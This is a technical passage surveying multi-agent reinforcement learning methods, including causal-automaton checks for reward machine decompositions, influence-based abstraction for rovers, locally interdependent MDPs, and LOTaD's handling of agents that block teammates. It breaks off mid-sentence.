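The bisimilarity check detects the fault because, after D and G, the composed subtasks can still reach a final state through P, but the team's machine is stuck in stage 4. The task fails Karimadini and Lin's conditions because P and G are both possible after the door opens, their order matters, and neither agent has both events in its set. DQPRM therefore rejects the task before training starts.

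### What agent 2 can infer from the open door

On the grid that Corazza and colleagues use, agent 1 cannot carry out the sequence D, G, P. A one-way ramp lies between the pipe and the door, and once agent 1 has gone down it to unlock the door, it cannot return to the pipe. Corazza and colleagues express this in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Their formula means that P never occurs after D. (One sentence in their paper gives the order the other way round, but only this reading fits the formula and their example.)

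The ramp rules out two of the ways the task could go:

| Sequence | Agent 1's subtask | Agent 2's subtask | Team objective | Possible with the ramp? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, D, G | Complete | Complete | Complete | Yes |
| D, P, G | Complete | Complete | Complete | No |
| D, G, P | Complete | Complete | Failed | No |
| D, G | Incomplete | Complete | Failed | Yes |

In every sequence the ramp allows, the team succeeds exactly when both agents complete their subtasks. Agent 2 can safely treat the open door as a sign that the pipe is fixed, as long as agent 1 completes its subtask.

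The last row shows the limit of this inference. Agent 1 can still go straight to the door and leave the pipe leaking, and agent 2 will then start the generator in the flood. This does not contradict the guarantee, because agent 1 has failed at its own subtask and can no longer complete it. The guarantee gives the conditions under which the team succeeds, but does not ensure that one agent's mistake will be harmless or that its teammate will notice it.

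### Checking only the sequences that can happen

Corazza and colleagues build facts like the ramp into the check. They start from a *temporal-logic-based causal diagram*, a graph in which an arrow from one temporal statement to another means that whenever the first is true, the second is too. *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal-Logic-Based Causal Diagrams* (Paliwal, Roy and colleagues, 2023) introduced these diagrams to reduce the exploration a learning agent needs. Each diagram can be converted into an automaton that accepts only the sequences of events that obey it.

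For the ramp, this *causal automaton* needs three states: "locked", "unlocked" and "impossible". D leads from "locked" to "unlocked", and P leads from "unlocked" to "impossible". No event leads out of "impossible", which is the only non-accepting state.

Let T be the team's reward machine, S the parallel composition of the projected machines, and C the causal automaton. The original check requires T and S to be bisimilar, written T ≅ S. The relaxed criterion is

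T ∥ C ≅ S ∥ C,

where ∥ stands for parallel composition. Here, a machine that has no transition for an event stays in its current state instead of blocking the event. A composed machine gives a reward only if C is in an accepting state, so sequences that break the rule earn nothing on either side.

The generator task passes. After P, D, G, both sides are in a final state. After D, G, P, the team's machine is in stage 4 and both subtasks are complete. This mismatch made the original check fail, but C is now in "impossible", so neither side gives a reward and the two results match. D, P, G also ends without reward on both sides. The team objective would have accepted that sequence, but it cannot happen on this grid, so withholding the reward has no effect.

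The original guarantee still holds if the rule about the ramp is true. In that case, C accepts every sequence of events that can occur on the grid, so adding C changes neither T's result nor S's. Under the relaxed criterion, T and S agree once C is added to both, so they must also agree on these sequences without it. S gives a reward exactly when every subtask is complete, so the team's task is complete if and only if every agent's subtask is. Real runs produce only sequences that can occur, so the earlier bounds on the team's success also hold, provided that the agents still synchronize on shared events and the local labelling functions still meet their conditions.

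Corazza and colleagues also proved that if a split passes the original check, it passes the relaxed one, whichever causal automaton the designer adds. The relaxed check therefore only adds to the tasks that a team can learn separately.

However, passing the relaxed criterion is no evidence that the causal automaton is correct. An automaton that rejected every sequence would make any split pass, because neither side would ever give a reward. The proof requires the rule to hold for every sequence with nonzero probability, and the designer must establish this separately.

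### Training with the rule

The same rule can shorten practice. When agent 1 trains alone and unlocks the door first, its projected machine still shows that only P is missing. The agent may spend the rest of the episode looking for a nonexistent way back to the pipe.

Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues (2025) present a method for avoiding such waste with single agents in *Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment*. In their example, a robot must bring either coffee or soda to an office. The soda is behind a one-way door, and the only way on from there leads through a flower pot that the robot must not knock over. A robot given a causal diagram with this information can end a practice episode as soon as it reaches the soda. They proved that learning with this method still converges to an optimal policy if the diagram is correct.

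For teams, the method works as follows:

1. Combine the agent's projected machine with a causal automaton.
2. Give a reward of −1 for any transition into the "impossible" state.
3. For each combined state, calculate the highest reward that the agent could still collect.
4. During training, end the episode when this value is 0.

If agent 1 unlocks the door before fixing the pipe, the only event that could complete its subtask is P, which now leads to "impossible". The highest reward still available is 0, so the episode ends and agent 1 starts again. Agent 2 practises separately with a door that opens with probability 0.3 at each step. Its subtask has no pipe, so it learns to go to the generator as soon as the door opens.

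Corazza and colleagues ran the generator experiment 50 times and recorded how many steps the team needed to complete the task as training went on. Their baseline was a central Q-learning controller without the causal rule. The rule improved performance even under central training. Agents that trained separately converged in about a tenth as many training steps.

Corazza and colleagues also ran 50 trials of a laboratory task in which two agents respond to either a fire or a radioactive spill, each with a probability of 50%. Agent 1 can detect only heat, and agent 2 only radiation. Both enter on a conveyor belt and must then meet at the right tool for the accident. The two accidents never happen together, so an agent that detects nothing could in principle conclude that the other kind has occurred. The researchers used one causal diagram to show that the split passes the relaxed criterion and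 another to shorten training for both agents. The agents learned the task and needed substantially less training than under the central controller.

Both experiments used causal rules that were true of the grid. They support the claim that separate training is faster when the rule is right, but they do not measure the effect of a wrong rule.

### If the rule is wrong

Suppose someone removes the ramp and the agents train on the original subtasks, without the rule that ends episodes early. Agent 1 can now complete P and D in either order, and discounting favours the shorter route. If the door is on the way to the pipe, agent 1 will unlock the door first. If it then needs six more steps to fix the pipe, while agent 2 needs only four to reach and start the generator, agent 2 will start the generator two steps too early every time and the team will always fail. Both agents still complete their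 subtasks in every run, so their rewards don't reveal the problem, and the formula for the team's success would give 100%.

A rule that is almost always true does less damage. If a fraction ε of the team's runs break the rule, the lower bound on the team's success falls by at most ε. For two agents that each succeed 95% of the time, the bound is 0.95 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.90 if the rule is always true, and 0.88 if 2% of runs break it. But ε depends on what the agents learn. If agent 1 finds a gap beside the ramp that makes its route shorter, it may learn to use the gap, and so break the rule, in every run.

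If training also uses the rule to end episodes early, removing the ramp has a different effect. Agent 1 still loses the episode whenever it unlocks the door first, so it learns to fix the pipe first, and the team succeeds. The rule no longer describes the grid correctly, but it works as an extra requirement in agent 1's subtask.

A designer could add that requirement deliberately and make agent 1's subtask "fix the pipe, then unlock the door". The composed subtasks would then allow only P, D, G, so they would no longer be equivalent to the team objective, which also accepts D, P, G. Completing both subtasks would still guarantee the team's success. This approach needs no ramp or extra message, but it works only where agent 1 can reach the pipe before the door.

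On a different grid, the same false rule could stop agent 1 from learning at all. If the pipe were behind the locked door, agent 1 would have to unlock the door to reach it. Training would end every episode as soon as the door was unlocked, so agent 1 would never receive a reward.

### Telling agent 2 about the pipe

The most direct remedy is to add P to agent 2's event set. The set then contains all three events, so no stages merge and agent 2's machine is the team's full six-stage machine. Agent 2 can tell stage 2 from stage 3, and the split passes the original check without any assumption about the ramp. The drawbacks are an extra communication link and a machine with six states instead of three. Agent 2 does not cause P and needs it only to know when to act. With Klukas and Neary's contracts, a designer can specify such needs separately for each occurrence of an event.

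The second theorem of Neary and colleagues, which is about agents on a grid, requires each local labelling function to return at most one event per step. The extra event violates this requirement. At the start, agent 2 cannot tell whether agent 1 is fixing the pipe or unlocking the door, so its function would have to return both P and D. The theorem therefore does not apply as it stands, although the guarantee about event sequences still holds. Setting the order of agent 1's two jobs in advance would solve this, because agent 2 would then have only one event to expect at a time.

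In larger tasks, it is harder to tell which agent should hear about which event. A valid decomposition always exists if every agent hears about everything, but this requires the constant communication that splitting was meant to avoid. *Communicate only when necessary* (Karimadini and Lin, 2011) gives a procedure that first removes redundant links and then adds new ones until all four conditions hold. Each new link can repair several violations but also create others, because the newly shared event may appear on more than one branch. Finding the smallest set of links can therefore require an exhaustive search. The paper also gives a simpler method that always produces a valid decomposition but may use more links than necessary.

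In the generator task, one link is enough. Whether using it is better than relying on the ramp depends partly on what happens when each fails. If the message about the pipe gets lost and agent 2 waits for confirmation, the generator stays off and the team does not finish. If the assumption about the ramp is false, agent 2 may start the generator in a flooded room.

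## Rovers that depend on each other's results: planning around what a teammate will probably do

In the generator task, a message or a ramp could make agent 2 certain that the pipe was fixed. Many agents can't be that certain, because a teammate's job may run late or fail. They can still plan well if they know how likely the teammate is to have finished by any given time.

*Influence-Based Policy Abstraction for Weakly-Coupled Dec-POMDPs* (Witwicki and Durfee, 2010) describes rovers and satellites that explore a distant planet. One rover must prepare site C before another can benefit from visiting it. A third rover needs six hours to drive to site A if it finds its own way, but if a satellite has planned the path, there is a 90% chance that the drive takes only three. The satellite's planning succeeds 80% of the time. The agents choose their policies in advance, aiming for the highest total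 value from all their tasks.

### Writing down a dependency

Becker, Zilberstein and Lesser (2004) gave problems of this kind a precise form in *Decentralized Markov Decision Processes with Event-Driven Interactions*. Each rover fully observes its own situation, such as its position and the time, but not its teammate's. A dependency has two parts:

- an event in one rover's task, which consists of particular transitions, such as "rover 1 was preparing site C and finished";
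- a set of state-action pairs of the other rover whose outcomes the event changes, such as "rover 2 is at site C and takes a sample".

Apart from the listed dependencies, the rovers have independent dynamics.

Becker and colleagues showed that the time needed to solve such a problem is at most exponential in the number of states and doubly exponential in the number of dependencies. For a general team problem, it can be doubly exponential in the number of states, and there are usually far more states than dependencies. The double exponential in dependencies arises because a rover's choice can depend on what it knows about all of them. It may have found each one satisfied, found it unsatisfied, or not yet tried it, so k dependencies give 3ᵏ combinations. A rover with two options must choose one for each combination, which gives 2 to the power 3ᵏ possible rules. That is 8 rules for one dependency,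 512 for two and about 134 million for three. If the number of dependencies can grow with the problem, the worst cases are still as hard as those of a general Dec-POMDP.

Witwicki and Durfee extended the model to rovers that can only partly observe even their own situation. They sort the features in a rover's model by who controls them. Nobody controls the time of day or the temperature, and the rover alone controls its position. Exactly one teammate controls a *nonlocal feature*, such as whether site C is ready, but the feature affects the outcome of the rover's own actions. It records whether a coordination event has happened.

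### What rover 2 needs to know about rover 1

Rover 1 may have a complicated policy for visiting several other sites before it prepares site C, but rover 2 doesn't need to know that policy. Witwicki and Durfee call the part that matters to rover 2 the *influence* of rover 1's policy, which is a probability distribution over the values of the nonlocal feature. In their simplest version, rover 1 can finish preparing the site only at hour 4, so the influence is just the probability that the site is ready then. All policies that differ only in what rover 1 does after hour 3 give the same probability, so rover 2 can treat them as one. If rover 1 can finish at any hour, rover 2 needs a probability for each hour.

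Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, compare this to a waiter who needs to know how long a dish will take but not how the cook prepares it. They developed the idea into a general method called *influence-based abstraction*. It starts from the full model of the team with the teammates' policies fixed, calculates the influence on one agent, and builds a smaller model that contains only that agent's local state and the influence. In this model,

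P(next local state) = Σᵤ P(next local state given u) × I(u),

where u ranges over the possible values of the outside variables that directly affect the agent, and I(u) is the probability of each value. The first factor also depends on the agent's present local state and action. For example, if the satellite has planned the path with probability 0.8 by the time the rover leaves, the chance of a three-hour drive is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.72.

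Oliehoek and colleagues proved that the policy an agent finds by planning in the smaller model is an exact best response, meaning that no other policy would do better with the same fixed teammates. However, calculating the influence exactly can be as hard as the problem it was meant to simplify.

### Waiting or leaving

Suppose rover 2 is at site C and has enough power for one job. A sample from site C is worth 10, but only after rover 1 has prepared the site. Rover 2 can check the site at hours 2 and 4, and after that it is too late to start. It could instead go to site D, where a sample is worth 6 if the rover leaves now, 3 if it leaves at hour 2, and nothing after that.

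Let p be the probability that site C is ready by hour 2, and q the probability that it is ready by hour 4. Rover 2 has three sensible plans:

- leave for site D now, for a value of 6;
- wait until hour 2 and go to site D if site C isn't ready, for 10p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 7p;
- wait until hour 4 if necessary, for 10q.

| Ready by hour 2 (p) | Ready by hour 4 (q) | Leave now | Wait until hour 2 | Wait until hour 4 | Best plan |
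|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 6 | 4.4 | 5 | Leave now |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 6 | 7.2 | 7 | Wait until hour 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 6 | 3.7 | 7 | Wait until hour 4 |

In the last two rows, site C is equally likely to be ready in the end, but the best plan differs because the timing differs. In the second row, if site C isn't ready at hour 2, it will be ready at hour 4 with probability (0.7 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25. Waiting is then worth 2.5, less than the 3 available at site D. In the third row, that probability is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and waiting is worth 6.7.

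A cruder alternative is to simulate the signal with a fixed probability, as DQPRM does in training. At 0.3 per hour, p would be 0.51 and q would be 0.76 whatever rover 1 was doing, so rover 2 would learn to wait until hour 4. In the first row, it would then earn 5 instead of 6.

### Why the agent's own history matters

Rover 2 revised its forecast at hour 2 because it saw that the site wasn't ready. Other observations can also change a forecast. In an example from Witwicki and Durfee, a cloudy morning may prevent the satellite from taking the pictures it needs to plan a path. A rover that remembers the clouds can expect less help in the afternoon, even if the sky has since cleared.

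Suppose half of all mornings are cloudy, and the satellite delivers a path with probability 0.8 after a clear morning and 0.2 after a cloudy one. A job that needs the path is worth 10, and a job that doesn't is worth 6. A rover that knows only the average probability, 0.5, values the first job at 5, so it always takes the second and gets 6. A rover that remembers the weather takes the first job after clear mornings, for an expected 8, and the second after cloudy ones, for 6, so it averages 7.

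An exact influence may therefore have to depend on the agent's entire history of actions and local states, which would make the small model large again, but often a few facts from that history are enough. Oliehoek and colleagues use a test from probabilistic network theory called *d-separation* to find a set of local variables that makes the rest of the history irrelevant to the forecast. In their version of the satellite example, a rover only has to remember whether a path has arrived and, if so, when. In another example, two robots search a house for a lost object, and each learns of the other's progress only when one of them finds it. To forecast where its teammate is, a robot needs to remember where it has already searched and that nobody has found the object yet.

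Witwicki and Durfee proved a similar result for their rovers. The influence needs to depend only on the history of the features an agent shares with others. So a teammate's own task can be very complicated without complicating the forecast, as long as the two agents share few features.

### Choosing influences together

A best response takes the teammates' policies as given, so it doesn't show whether the teammates should have chosen differently. Suppose rover 1 can choose between three plans, which produce the three rows of the earlier table:

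| Rover 1's plan | Value of rover 1's own tasks | Influence (p, q) | Rover 2's best value | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own samples first | 5 | 0.2, 0.5 | 6 | 11 |
| Site C first | 4 | 0.6, 0.7 | 7.2 | 11.2 |
| One sample, then site C | 4.5 | 0.1, 0.7 | 7 | 11.5 |

If rover 2 plans to leave for site D now, preparing site C early doesn't help the team, so rover 1 does best to collect its own samples first. Given that plan, rover 2 does best to leave now. Neither rover can improve the total by changing its plan alone, so the team stays at 11 although 11.5 is possible. To find the better pair of plans, the rovers have to compare influences together, counting both the value rover 1 loses and the value rover 2 gains from each one.

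Witwicki and Durfee's algorithm, optimal influence-space search, does this by putting the agents in order. The first agent works out every influence it could exert and the best value it could get from its own tasks while exerting it. For each of these influences, the next agent builds its small model and does the same. The last agent influences nobody, so it only computes a best response. The values then pass back up the chain, and the team keeps the combination with the highest total. This works because the team's reward, for example the sum of the agents' rewards, never falls when one agent's own reward rises.

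To find the possible influences without listing every policy, an agent solves a series of optimization problems. In each, it checks whether some policy puts the probability in a given interval. If one does, the agent records that probability and searches the intervals on either side of it. Otherwise it discards the interval.

An agent subject to several influences may also need their joint distribution. Suppose a satellite has time to plan only one of two paths for a rover, and picks each with probability 0.5. The rover always receives exactly one path, but if it treated the two forecasts as independent, it would expect both paths a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time. It would then wrongly conclude that a job needing both paths is possible, and that it might not get a path for a job that could use either one.

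Witwicki and Durfee compared their influence search with two earlier exact methods, each on 25 random problems with one satellite and one rover. They varied how tightly the time window limited the satellite's task. The earlier methods took about the same time throughout, while influence search became much faster as the window narrowed and fewer distinct influences remained. They expected influence search to be less useful for agents that depend heavily on each other.

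They then tested teams of four agents in a chain, each influencing the next, on ten problems that were too large for the earlier methods. The best joint plans were worth 22.7% more than plans the agents made without coordinating. Finding them took 3,832 seconds on average. When the search treated probabilities within 0.1 of each other as equal, it took 209 seconds and kept 99% of the value. With a threshold of 0.2, it took 80 seconds and kept 92%.

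### Learning to predict the rest of a city

All of these methods need a full model of the team and its surroundings. For large systems, Suau, He and colleagues (2022) replaced the exact influence with a learned forecast in *Distributed Influence-Augmented Local Simulators for Parallel MARL in Large Networked Systems*. They gave each agent its own small simulator and a neural network that predicts what will enter that simulator from outside.

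In the traffic task, each agent controls the lights at one intersection and sees only the cars nearby. Its network predicts whether a car will arrive from each of the four incoming lanes. In the warehouse task, each robot collects items within a five-by-five region and shares the shelves at the edges with four neighbours it cannot see. Its network predicts where those neighbours are, and if one is at a shelf with an item, the simulator removes the item.

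Training alternates between two stages. First, all the agents act together for a short time in a simulator of the whole system, and the networks learn from the recorded data. Then each agent trains alone in its own small simulator, in parallel, until the next update. With 100 intersections, this took less than 6 hours, while training everyone in the full simulator would have taken more than 10 days. The agents also performed better on average than those trained together in the full simulator, which often settled on poor policies. Suau and colleagues suggest that separate simulators help because the networks' forecasts stay fixed between updates, which keeps each agent's surroundings stable, whereas the surroundings of the walker and the opener changed as they learned together.

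The forecasts still had to be reasonably good, since agents with untrained networks did badly. The networks needed retraining at least every million steps in a city of 25 intersections, but training them once at the start was enough in a warehouse of 25 robots, where retraining every 100,000 steps made the robots perform worse.

Suau and colleagues also derived a bound on the harm from an outdated forecast. If two forecasts differ by at most ξ, summed over the possible outcomes and averaged over the agent's histories, then the value of a policy over H steps differs by at most

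R × H(H + 1)/2 × ξ,

where R is the largest reward for one step. With six steps, rewards of at most 1 and ξ = 0.01, the difference is at most 0.21. If the best action is always ahead of the next best by more than twice that, or 0.42, the outdated forecast leads to the same policy as the correct one.

Before this work on teams, Suau and colleagues tested the approach with a single learning agent. In *Influence-Augmented Local Simulators* (2022), they compared a learned forecast with fixed probabilities measured in the full simulator. The warehouse robot learned the basic strategy with the fixed probabilities, but it needed the learned forecast to find the best policies.

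These methods suit systems in which regions affect each other through a few known variables, such as cars crossing a boundary. The designer has to identify those variables and still needs a full simulator to collect data. In the team experiments, each agent was rewarded only for its own region, so the high average reward doesn't show whether local success adds up to a shared goal. *Influence-Augmented Online Planning for Complex Environments* (He, Suau and Oliehoek, 2020) uses learned forecasts for planning and warns that a forecast may fail on rare inputs, with catastrophic results in critical systems.

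More recent work has extended the idea to what a teammate believes. *Latent Perspective-Taking via a Schrödinger Bridge in Influence-Augmented Local Models* (Alcedo, Lima and Alami, 2026) trains a robot to follow another agent to an unknown destination on a grid. The robot estimates the other agent's beliefs about its surroundings from its own point of view and the other's position. In early results, it learned faster and earned more reward than a robot that received the other agent's true current beliefs but no history. The method assumes that both agents perceive and act in the same way.

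Rover 2 could see for itself whether site C was ready, but news from a distant teammate may arrive late. In *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026) introduced a planning model with a probability distribution over when agents can next share what they have done and observed. That distribution can depend on the agents' actions, so a plan can include a detour to a place with better reception. They tested an exact algorithm for the model on standard problems and on a simulated medical evacuation in which aircraft and boats had unreliable communication.

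### Agents that affect each other only at short range

When robots move, the pairs that can affect each other change from step to step, so a fixed list of dependencies can't capture them. *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP* (DeWeese and Qu, 2024) uses distance instead. Each agent moves at most one unit per step, and two agents can affect each other's rewards, for example by colliding, only when they are within a distance R. Agents can see and communicate up to a larger distance V, and can pass information along a chain of agents in range.

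Two agents that are out of contact are more than V apart. Even if they move straight towards each other, the distance shrinks by at most 2 per step, so they need at least about (V − R)/2 steps to come within R, the distance at which they can interact. With a discount factor γ below 1, anything that far ahead counts for less. DeWeese and Qu showed that some policies with limited vision perform nearly as well as the best plan for a team whose agents see everything.

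DeWeese and Qu (2025), in *Thinking Beyond Visibility*, extended this to a large class of policies that can take unseen agents into account. These policies work in two phases:

1. Before the agents start, the designer solves a simpler problem in which agents that lose contact never interact again. The distance for losing contact in this problem, the "thinking radius", can be larger than V.
2. At each step, every group of agents in contact guesses where the unseen agents are, in a way that fits what the group can see. It takes the first action of the plan for that situation, then repeats the process at the next step.

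An agent can guess that nobody else is nearby, or it can base its guess on memory. With memory, agents keep estimating the positions of agents they have seen before and share these estimates with their group.

DeWeese and Qu proved that, for every policy in this class, the loss compared with the best fully informed plan is at most a constant times γᶜ, where c is (V − R)/2 rounded down. Every two extra units of vision multiply the bound by γ. If γ is 0.9, reducing the bound to a tenth takes 44 more units of vision, because 0.9²² is about 0.1. The 2024 paper had already shown that, apart from constant factors, no better general bound is possible.

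The constant is large, so the bound is uninformative when agents can see only a short distance. If γ is 0.9 and the team's reward at each step is between −1 and 1, the total discounted rewards of any two policies differ by at most 20, but the bound falls below 20 only when V exceeds R by more than 70 units. At shorter ranges, the result depends on which policy in the class the designer chooses.

DeWeese and Qu show the difference memory can make with two agents in a corridor. The leftmost square earns 200 per step and the rightmost earns 50, but agents that share a square receive a penalty of 500. One agent already occupies the left end, and the other starts two squares away and can see only one square ahead. Without memory, the second agent steps left, sees its teammate and turns back towards the right end. One step later the teammate is out of sight, so the agent forgets it and turns left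 again. This repeats forever, and the team scores 2,000, all of it from the first agent. With memory and a thinking radius of 4, the second agent reaches the right end and the team scores 2,328, compared with 2,405 for a fully informed team. With memory and a radius of 2, the second agent still goes back and forth.

Memory helps only with agents that a robot has met. In another simulation, two agents approach the same target from opposite sides and pay a penalty whenever they are within 20 units of each other. They can see only 20.5 units and first notice each other when they are already too close. Agents with memory back away, take turns and score −202, while those without memory keep returning and score −1,088. A fully informed team would have sent one agent first and scored 9. If all agents start in view of each other and nothing in the environment is random, the policy with memory approaches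 the fully informed optimum as the thinking radius and planning horizon grow.

In the basic model, agents that come too close lose reward but never stop each other from moving. DeWeese and Qu also proved a version of the bound for agents that can block nearby teammates. The loss still shrinks by a factor of γ for every two units of vision, but the constant now grows with the number of agents.

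## The repairs task: a finished agent that blocks its teammate

An agent can block a teammate even after finishing its own work. Shah, Lauffer and colleagues (2025) designed a task where this happens in *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams*. Three robots move on a seven-by-twelve grid. Two of them, no matter which, must first meet at headquarters, which sends a ready signal to a red and a yellow repair station. The team must then visit both stations, in either order. The stations lie in a hazardous area that holds only one robot at a time. Nobody knows about this area in advance, so it does not appear in the team's reward machine. Each robot observes only its own position.

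Suppose agents 1 and 2 meet at headquarters, and then agent 3 has to visit the yellow station and agent 2 the red one. After the signal, the team's machine accepts the two visits in either order. The machines for agents 2 and 3 each require the signal and then that agent's own visit. Their composition allows the same two orders, so this part of the split passes the bisimilarity check.

On the grid, the split can fail as follows:

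1. Agent 3 enters the hazardous area and reaches the yellow station, which completes its subtask.
2. Agent 2 arrives at the edge of the area but cannot enter while agent 3 is inside.
3. Agent 3 knows nothing of agent 2's subtask and gains nothing by leaving, so it may stay until the episode ends.

If agent 2 enters first, it can keep agent 3 out in the same way.

The theorem of Neary and colleagues still holds, because agent 2 has not completed its subtask. But practice scores don't reveal this problem. Each agent can succeed every time when it practices alone, yet the team fails every time if agent 3 always enters the area first and stays there. The task has *dependent dynamics*, meaning that agent 2's chance of entering the area depends on where agent 3 is.

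A designer who knew about the area could require agents to leave it as part of each subtask. Klukas and Neary instead assume every agent has an idle behaviour that keeps it from interfering with its teammates. Shah and colleagues wanted a method for agents that have to discover such obstacles during training.

### Valid, feasible and efficient splits

Shah and colleagues distinguish three properties of a split. Validity, which the bisimilarity check tests, depends only on the automata. A split is *feasible* if agents can learn to complete their subtasks in the actual environment. Among feasible splits, the most *efficient* one completes the task fastest. The repairs task has examples of each:

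| Split | Valid? | Result on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 meet. Agent 2 visits red, and agent 3 visits yellow without hearing the signal. | No | Agent 3 may visit its station too early. |
| Agents 1 and 2 meet. Agent 2 visits red and agent 3 visits yellow, both after the signal. | Yes | Not feasible if the first to finish stays in the area. |
| Agents 1 and 2 meet. Agent 2 visits both stations. | Yes | Feasible if the others stay out of the area, but slow. |
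| Agents 1 and 3 meet. Agent 2 visits yellow and leaves the area, and agent 3 visits red. | Yes | Faster, if agent 2 does leave. |

The last split is faster because two agents share the visits, but it works only if agent 2 learns to make room for its teammate, which the reward machine does not require. Whether a split is feasible therefore depends on how the agents learn as well as on the map. If each agent learns only from its own subtask's reward, the safe choice is to send one agent to both stations.

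### Choosing a split during training

Shah and colleagues' method, Learning Optimal Task Decompositions (LOTaD), tries several valid splits while the agents learn. It starts with an earlier procedure, ATAD, which generates and scores valid splits. A split scores well if the agents' local event sets are small and similar in size. LOTaD keeps the ten highest-scoring splits. The scores use no information about the map, so all ten could be poor.

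Learning a separate set of policies for every split would take too long. LOTaD instead trains a single neural network, and each agent runs its own copy. The network's inputs are:

- the agent's own observation;
- the split in use for this episode;
- the current state of the agent's subtask;
- the team's task and its current stage.

Learning under one split can therefore help an agent under another. An agent whose only subtask was to reach headquarters already knows part of the route when a later split requires it to go to headquarters and then to the red station.

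After each episode, LOTaD updates an estimate of how well the agents do at each subtask. If r₁, …, r_H are the rewards from the H episodes in which an agent has tried a subtask, the estimate is

V = r_H + α r_{H−1} + α² r_{H−2} + …

When α is below 1, recent episodes count for more, which makes sense because the policy keeps changing. If α is 0.5, two failures followed by two successes give 1.5, and the reverse order gives 0.375. But Shah and colleagues set α to 1 in their experiments, so both orders would give 2. Taken literally, the estimate is then a running total, which favours splits that the agents have tried more often.

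The score of a split is the average of its subtasks' estimates. LOTaD chooses the next split with an *upper confidence bound* rule, a standard solution to "bandit" problems, in which a learner must repeatedly choose between options of unknown value. In a common form, the rule picks the option with the highest value of

average reward + β√(ln N / n),

where N is the total number of trials, n is the number of trials of this option, and β sets how much to explore. Suppose that after 100 episodes, one split has averaged 0.6 over 60 trials and another has averaged 0.4 over five. With β = 0.5, the value Shah and colleagues used, the first gets 0.6 + 0.14 = 0.74 and the second 0.4 + 0.48 = 0.88. The agents try the second split next, because five trials say little about it.

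This process can detect infeasible splits, because a blocked agent earns nothing and lowers the split's score. But the score is an average, so it can be fairly high even when the team always fails. If two agents always complete their subtasks and the third never does, the average success rate is 0.67. If each agent instead succeeds 60% of the time, the average is lower, but the team could succeed in up to 60% of episodes. The lowest of the three rates would be a stricter score.

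### A reason to leave the area

LOTaD deals with blocking by showing agents the current stage of the team's task and giving them a small reward when the whole team finishes, in addition to the main reward for their own subtasks.

A small reward can be enough because a finished agent has nothing else to gain. Suppose the team reward is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.95. If agent 3 leaves the area and agent 2 reaches the red station ten steps later, leaving is worth 0.1 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.06, while staying is worth 0.

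Shah and colleagues tested LOTaD in five environments, with five random seeds in each:

- the repairs task;
- the three-agent buttons task of Neary and colleagues;
- a task in which two agents press four buttons, yellow before red;
- two kitchens from the game Overcooked, in which two agents cook and deliver a soup. In one, the agents work in separate rooms. In the other, the pot is at the end of a narrow corridor, so an agent that has put in the onions must move away before its teammate can serve the soup.

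Shah and colleagues compared LOTaD with two baselines. The first trained agents on the split that ATAD scored highest, breaking ties arbitrarily. The second gave every agent the whole task. LOTaD earned more reward than both in all five environments, and agents given the whole task earned the least. The ATAD baseline varied widely between runs because many splits tied for the highest score and some of them suited the map badly. The comparison somewhat favours LOTaD, since they reported the best current result among its ten splits.

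They then removed the team's task from the network's inputs. Without it, the agents largely failed the repairs task, and they learned more slowly and less reliably in the kitchen with the corridor. The change made little difference in the other three environments, where agents do not block each other. This supports the idea that the extra input helps with blocking in particular.

The reason the input matters so much is less clear. An agent knows when its own subtask is complete, so it could in principle learn to leave the area every time it finishes, without knowing what its teammates still have to do. Knowing the team's stage may help mainly during learning, by making it easier to predict when the team reward will arrive. Shah and colleagues did not report a test without the team reward, so its separate effect is unknown. When Klukas and Neary later reran LOTaD and both baselines, they left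 out the repairs task and the kitchen with the corridor, the two environments in which agents block each other.

Shah and colleagues ran another experiment on the four-button task, with ten seeds, in which they varied the number of candidate splits. With very few candidates, a good split was less likely to be among them, and very many took too long to explore. They caution that randomness and the choice of task may have affected this result.

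### What the remedy costs

Every agent must now know the stage of the team's task, so it must learn of every event that changes the stage. In the three-agent buttons task, projection left agent 1 with three of the eight events, but under LOTaD it needs all eight. The messages are short, since three bits can encode eight stages, and agents still keep their positions private and choose their own actions. But each agent needs a working link to the rest of the team throughout the task. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this much sharing may be impractical in some settings.

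The agents also have to train together. An agent trained alone, as in DQPRM, would never meet a teammate in the hazardous area, so it would never learn to make room for one.

A small team reward also has little effect when helping would delay an agent's own subtask. In a hypothetical variant of the repairs task, the team can succeed only if agent 3 lets agent 2 go first. If agent 3 goes first, it finishes at step 10 and earns 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. If it waits, both agents finish at step 20, and agent 3 earns 0.36 for its subtask and 0.04 from the team reward. Agent 3 would therefore earn more by going first, even though the team would then fail.

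Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2025), in *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this conflict by making the team's success the main reward. They add a term that helps each agent learn its own task without changing which team policy is best. Let Φ be 1 if the agent's own task is complete and 0 otherwise. At each step, the agent receives

team reward + γ × (Φ after the step) − (Φ before the step).

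With γ = 0.95, an agent receives a reward of 0.95 for completing its task and then loses 0.05 at every later step. If the episode lasts another 100 steps, the discounted losses cancel all but 0.006 of that reward. The agent gets an early signal that it did something useful, but over a long episode almost all of its net reward comes from the team's success.

In the experiments, teams of two or four agents had to reach tokens in rooms whose doors opened only while someone stood on the right button. Without the extra term, all the learned policies remained stuck at poor solutions, but with it, agents learned to help each other. In one run, an agent with no task of its own opened a door so that its teammate could take a shorter route, then stayed out of the way. However, this method requires even more information than LOTaD, because every agent observes the full state of the environment and every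 teammate's remaining task.

### The terms that local rewards leave out

The blocking in the repairs task is an instance of a general problem, which Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, describe in terms of gradients. Many learning algorithms improve a policy by estimating the gradient of the expected reward, which shows how small changes to the policy would raise or lower that reward. In their model, the team's expected reward J is the sum of the agents' own expected rewards, J¹ to Jᴺ. The gradient for agent j's policy is therefore also a sum:

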